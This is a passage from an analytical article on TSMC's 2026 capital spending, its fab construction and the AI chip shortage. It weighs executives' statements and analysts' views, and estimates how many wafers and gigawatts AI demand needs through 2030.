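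TSMC also raised its 2026 budget during the year. It set the budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January, said in April that it expected to reach the top of that range, and raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. In October it left the budget unchanged but raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, Wallstreetcn reported, and UBS expects $90 billion.

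These sums are very large, but TSMC's revenue has grown almost as fast. Its capital expenditure is now about 35% of revenue, well below the share in 2021. Wei said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its tools, so some of the latest increase buys no extra capacity. The 2026 budget is about 51% of the previous year's revenue, the measure used for Chang's 2010 plan, and by that standard Wei is nearly as bold as Chang was.

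When asked in January whether AI demand was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said "I'm also very nervous about it" and warned that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to "customers' customers", mostly the cloud companies that buy the finished AI chips. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found them "very rich".

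This was a sensible check, but the cloud companies weren't neutral, because they want more chips and would not have to pay for an idle fab. Their finances have also become more stretched since January. TSMC's other check is more reliable. By July it was tracking the progress of data-centre buildings and server racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage.

TSMC is also taking stakes in AI companies. In July Wei said the company did not invest in its customers' customers. In November its board approved investing up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Those sums are tiny compared with TSMC's capital budget, but if AI demand collapsed, the company would lose money on its shares and its fabs at the same time.

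### Brake or safety valve

Ben Thompson of Stratechery calls TSMC a brake on the AI buildout, because its caution leaves the hyperscalers with the risk of too few chips. That risk is easy to overlook because lost revenue is less visible than an empty fab. Asking TSMC to build more amounts to asking it to take the risk back, which it has already declined to do.

The fall in spending that Thompson points to was fairly small. If TSMC had kept spending at its 2022 level through 2023 and 2024, it would have spent about $12 billion more, which is little more than half the price of a gigafab. To prevent the present shortage, it would have had to raise spending sharply in 2023, when its revenue was falling and it had just been through a wave of excess orders. Few managers would have done that, though Chang did something similar in 2009.

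Thompson's remedy is serious competition from Samsung or Intel, which would also add their capacity to TSMC's. But they need customers first, and each customer has good reasons to stay with TSMC. Wei said in January that designing a product for a new process takes two to three years, and increasing production takes another one to two. A company that switched in 2026 would get its chips in volume between 2029 and 2031.

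Competition may already be having some effect. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, but he welcomes competition in packaging because TSMC's own packaging shortage limits its wafer sales.

More competition among chipmakers would help less if a shortage of chipmaking tools is limiting supply. In July Wendell Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that by December Wei was blaming the wafer shortage on a lack of tools, in front of the toolmakers' chief executives. Samsung and Intel buy many of their tools from the same suppliers, so in the short run they would partly be competing with TSMC for the same tools. TSMC may still be partly responsible for the shortage, since toolmakers also plan around their customers' orders.

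Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, thinks TSMC's restraint is good for everyone because it is helping the world avoid an AI bubble. He made the argument at the 2026 Sohn Investment Conference, according to Liang in *TSMC's cautious capex is averting an AI bubble, says investor*. Baker is an investor, and scarcity benefits anyone who owns shares in chip companies by keeping prices and profits high, so there is reason to look for the argument from other sources too.

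Ben Bajarin, Goldberg's opponent in the podcast debate, made a similar argument. He said that investors in canals, railways and 3G networks overbuilt badly, but that the slow pace of building fabs and data centres makes this less likely with AI. He expects demand in 2028 to be 5% to 10% above supply. Goldberg expects a glut that year, with foundries cutting prices to keep their machines busy. If Goldberg is right, even TSMC's cautious expansion will have been too fast.

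Thompson and Baker agree that TSMC is holding the buildout back, but they disagree about whether the chips it doesn't make would have earned their cost. The shortage doesn't show who is right, because real demand and padded orders look the same while chips are scarce. Thompson's argument is stronger for 2023 and 2024, since AI revenue exceeded TSMC's forecasts and customers have kept its advanced fabs full. Whether the fabs TSMC is starting now will earn their cost is a separate question. Wei said in October that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* ("TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record").

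The best test will come in 2028 and 2029, when those fabs open. If customers fill them without large price cuts, TSMC could have built more. If customers cancel orders as waiting times shorten, much of the demand was exaggerated. Some evidence should arrive sooner. Rents for older AI chips would fall if the world already had enough computing power, and the hyperscalers' accounts will show whether their AI revenue exceeds the depreciation on their chips. Contracts that obliged customers to pay for capacity whether or not they used it would be stronger evidence, because customers who sign them have a reason not to overstate their needs.

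## How many fabs have been built and how many AI may need

By October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 plants under way, about twice the largest request Chang described. But some of these plants package chips instead of making them, most seem to be much smaller than a gigafab, and few will produce anything before 2027.

### What TSMC has built and begun

In May 2026, TSMC vice president Bor-Zen Tien counted 18 new fabs and packaging plants under construction or with ground recently broken, as Brown reported in *TSMC Symposium* (2026). Five were for packaging and the other 13 for making chips. TSMC had opened about four fabs a year over the previous seven years, and its pace in 2025 and 2026 was twice that.

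The later counts conflict. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, spoke at a trade show in Taipei on 2 September. The Taipei Times reported that he gave a total of 25 plants, including 13 in Taiwan. Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026) ("TSMC: AI demand growing faster than in 30 years"), the fullest account, gives 13 in Taiwan, five or six abroad and nearly 20 in all. Those numbers add up, whereas a total of 25 would need 12 plants abroad.

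The same confusion followed Wei's call with analysts in October. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) ("TSMC to expand 2 nm capacity") and Wallstreetcn's summary of the call both give the number of plants as nearly 25. But in the transcript below Wallstreetcn's summary, Wei says nearly 20, again with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The 25 may come from an older report by 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial website, which counted at least 25 plants that TSMC would finish over several years.

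Even "nearly 20" may include some plants that TSMC has not started building. Hou described 13 plants as under construction in Taiwan at once, but TSMC said in July that it was building them "over the next several years".

According to Newtalk, Hou also said that the forecast of the equipment TSMC would need to buy in 2026 to satisfy its customers had grown by 90% since the end of 2025. It reached 1.5 times the original figure after one quarter and 1.9 times by July. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) also describes the 90% as growth in equipment demand. The Taipei Times reported it as growth in TSMC's capital expenditure, which can't be right, because the midpoint of the budget rose only from $54 billion to $62 billion, or 15%. The gap between 90% and 15% suggests that TSMC could not get most of the extra machines in 2026.

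| Site | Product | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm chips | Producing since 2024 | Brown |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm chips | Producing since late 2025, with more buildings to come | Wallstreetcn, Brown |
| Tainan, two new fabs | 3 nm chips | Production due in early 2027 and early 2028 | Wallstreetcn |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm chips | Building finished; production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Wallstreetcn |
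| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm chips | Production due in 2028 | Wallstreetcn |
| Taichung | Advanced chips | Production due in 2028 | Brown |
| Germany | 12 to 28 nm chips for cars and industry | Not yet producing | Brown |

Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that TSMC has also begun mass production at its first packaging plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. Since Chang's speech at the opening of the Kumamoto plant, TSMC has started making chips at three other new sites, all of which can make AI processors.

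These plants are also smaller than the ones in Chang's story, if he meant gigafabs. TSMC tends to count each building on a site as a fab. 鉅亨網 lists four buildings at Hsinchu and four at Taichung, and the first Hsinchu building would reach 10,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year. If four buildings make up one gigafab, each can start about 25,000 wafers a month. The 13 chip fabs in the May count would then add about 325,000 wafers a month, or a little over three gigafabs. That is close to the smallest request Chang described, and some of that capacity is for phones and cars.

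### The shortage in 2026

Hou said even this programme could not meet demand. In June, Wei called the year's growth "insane" and said supply restrictions were everywhere (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for the most advanced wafers at 110% to 120% of capacity. This is a consultancy's rough estimate, and it would be too high if customers padded their orders. If it is right, the shortage in mid-2026 equalled the output of one or two fabs rather than ten.

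The shortage is worst at 3 nm, because all the main AI accelerators are moving to that process in 2026. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) announced an exception for 3 nm, with new fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Kumamoto. In October Wei added the second Tainan fab to the plan. None of these fabs will produce chips before 2027, so TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and using its 7 nm and 5 nm fabs to support 3 nm production.

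The second Kumamoto fab shows why TSMC can't simply use whatever capacity it has. It was due to open in 2027 and make 6 and 7 nm chips. By December 2025, demand for those chips had weakened and TSMC's main fabs in Taichung were underused, because Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon were moving to newer processes. TSMC had stopped construction at Kumamoto and was considering making 4 nm chips there instead, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Weighs Shifting Kumamoto 2nd Plant from 6nm/7nm to 4nm* (2025).

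Two months later, TSMC chose 3 nm for its second plant in Japan. Financial News' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips at Second Plant in Japan* (2026) reports that the cost rose from $12.2 billion to about $17 billion, and TSMC now plans to start production in 2028. TSMC had spare 7 nm capacity while its AI customers were short of chips, so finishing the fab as planned would have done little to ease the shortage.

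### From wafers to gigawatts

People who plan data centres count in gigawatts of electricity. To compare their plans with Chang's fabs, we need to know how many AI chips a fab can make and how much power they draw:

accelerators a year = wafers a month × 12 × chips per wafer × yield ÷ chips per accelerator

gigawatts = accelerators a year × kilowatts per accelerator ÷ 1,000,000

A gigafab starts processing 100,000 wafers a month. The largest AI chips measure about 800 mm², and about 60 of them fit on a wafer after allowing for space lost at the round edge. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so we assume 60% of the chips work. That gives 36 good chips a wafer, close to the 35 that Aschenbrenner used for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, joins two such chips. We also assume each Rubin needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data centre.

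One gigafab would make 100,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 21.6 million accelerators a year. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 54 gigawatts, so each gigawatt of accelerators would take about 22,000 wafers.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has published a much higher figure. According to the investment platform Longport, he calculates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm and another 6,000 at 5 nm. His figure covers the whole data centre, so it probably includes the central processors and network chips that the formula leaves out, but these are unlikely to explain all of the 2.5-fold difference. Low yields alone would explain it only if about 24% of the chips worked. It seems best to treat the two results as the ends of a range.

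| | One gigafab | Ten gigafabs |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Accelerators a year, by the formula | 21.6 million | 216 million |
| Power they draw, by the formula | 54 gigawatts | 540 gigawatts |
| Power at Patel's 55,000 wafers a gigawatt | 22 gigawatts | 218 gigawatts |

Even by Patel's figure, ten gigafabs making only AI chips would produce enough chips each year to use about 45% of the electricity the United States now generates. By the formula's figure, those chips would use more electricity than the country generates. Chang had good reason to find ten fabs hard to believe, at least if he meant gigafabs and the next few years.

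### How many wafers AI takes now

Nobody publishes the number of wafers that go into AI accelerators, but it can be estimated in several ways. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of advanced chip production in 2025. If TSMC's advanced capacity was still the 400,000 wafers a month that Aschenbrenner estimated for 2024, 12% would be 48,000 wafers a month. TSMC has expanded since then, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

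Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, and we can do the same for 2026. TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and 3 nm chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers brought in 85% of the total, 3 nm wafers earned about $13 billion. A common estimate of their price is $20,000 to $25,000 each, which means TSMC sold 175,000 to 218,000 of them a month. If AI took just under 60% of those, which is SemiAnalysis's figure, it used about 105,000 to 130,000 a month. This leaves out the AI chips that TSMC still makes at 5 nm, but it may include some processors that aren't accelerators.

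The hyperscalers' spending provides a check on this estimate. The four largest expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, which would buy 15 to 24 gigawatts of data centres at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. At Patel's rate, those data centres would need roughly 70,000 to 110,000 3 nm wafers a month. Not all of that money goes to AI, but other companies buy AI chips too.

| | Wafers a month |
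|---|---|
| Low end of Chang's range | 30,000 |
| AI accelerators in 2025 | About 48,000 |
| AI in 2026, from hyperscalers' spending | 70,000 to 110,000 |
| AI in 2026, from 3 nm revenue | 105,000 to 130,000 |
| Geometric midpoint of Chang's range | 173,000 |
| Top of Chang's range (ten gigafabs) | 1,000,000 |

AI therefore uses the output of roughly one gigafab, well above the bottom of Chang's range and about a tenth of the way to the top. Its demand could reach the geometric midpoint of the range as early as 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take 86% of 3 nm output that year, which would be 150,000 to 190,000 wafers a month even if that output did not grow.

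These totals include existing capacity, but Chang seems to have been talking about new capacity. AI already used up to 40,000 wafers a month in 2024, so its use has grown by less than one gigafab's capacity since then. Much of that growth came from capacity that phones and computers used to fill. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now going to smartphones would make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

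### Forecasts to 2030

The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which estimates how large a single training run could get. Epoch AI projected the growth of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, then allowed for the chips that other companies and ordinary users would need. It concluded that one developer could have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for training in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. At 36 chips a wafer, one gigafab could make 100 million H100s in a little over two years. Epoch AI found that electricity would limit training more than the supply of chips would.

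Packaging and memory were the main constraints at first. Epoch AI estimates that the four big chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, which left them almost no other buyers to outbid. They could still get more advanced wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, because only 12% of those wafers went to AI. According to Brown, TSMC says its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging that joins processors to their memory, will now grow by more than 80% a year for several years. That is far faster than TSMC can add fabs, so the shortage has been moving towards wafers.

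Patel expects the supply of ASML's lithography machines to be the limit on chip production by 2030. Each year ASML makes about 70 of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Patel thinks it will struggle to make more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. According to Longport's account, the machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data centre. At $250 million to $400 million each, that is three to five machines.

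ASML's output sets a rough ceiling on how many gigafabs AI could add by 2030. If output rises steadily from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, ASML will make about 425 in those five years. Used only for AI, they could support another 85 to 140 gigawatts of chips a year. At Patel's rate, that is 390,000 to 650,000 wafers a month, or four to six and a half gigafabs. To reach ten gigafabs by 2030, AI would need the top of that range plus nearly all of the 400,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that TSMC had in 2024, leaving almost nothing for phones, computers and cars.

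In May Kevin Zhang, another TSMC executive, gave the company's own forecast for worldwide chip sales, Brown reports. He predicted that they would reach $1.5 trillion in 2030 and that AI and high-performance computing would account for about 55%, or $825 billion. If chips are 60% to 70% of the cost of a data centre, $825 billion would buy the chips for roughly 25 to 45 gigawatts of data centres a year. The forecast already looks low, because if hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027 and put most of it into data centres, chips alone could cost them more than $600 billion.

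The figures of 25 and 140 gigawatts differ partly because the first reflects what customers might buy and the second what machines could make. Where the actual figure falls between them may depend on electricity. At 140 gigawatts, each year's chips would add demand equal to more than a quarter of the electricity the United States now generates. Smaller suppliers could also slow production. The Taipei Times reports that the chairman of Unimicron, which makes the boards that chips sit on, warned that the industry relies on small and medium-sized Japanese companies for critical tools and materials.

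Wei expects the supply chain to balance eventually, because companies "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". He may be right, but toolmakers told him they were short of parts themselves, and a shortage that far up the chain takes longer to fix.

### Whether efficient AI needs fewer chips

All these forecasts could be far too high if developers find ways to make AI do more with the same chips. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

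An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that, so 32,000 of them could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. At 36 chips a wafer, those chips would take about 900 wafers, which a gigafab starts in less than seven hours. Final training runs of this size can't fill even one fab. But algorithmic progress also adds to demand, because the experiments that find better algorithms need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

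Using AI is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If people kept asking the same questions of equally good models, the world would soon have far too many chips.

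So far they have instead moved to better models, which cost more to run, and given AI longer jobs. Wei told analysts in April that AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, were causing another jump in the amount of text that models process. A company that would not pay $100 to have AI check a contract may have it check every contract when the price falls to $1.

This can't continue forever for any single task, since a company has a limited number of contracts. The fabs that TSMC starts building now will sell most of their chips in 2029 and later. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the work people now do with AI will cost about 1/2,000 as much in three years. Almost everything those fabs make will then have to go to uses that are rare today or that nobody has thought of yet.
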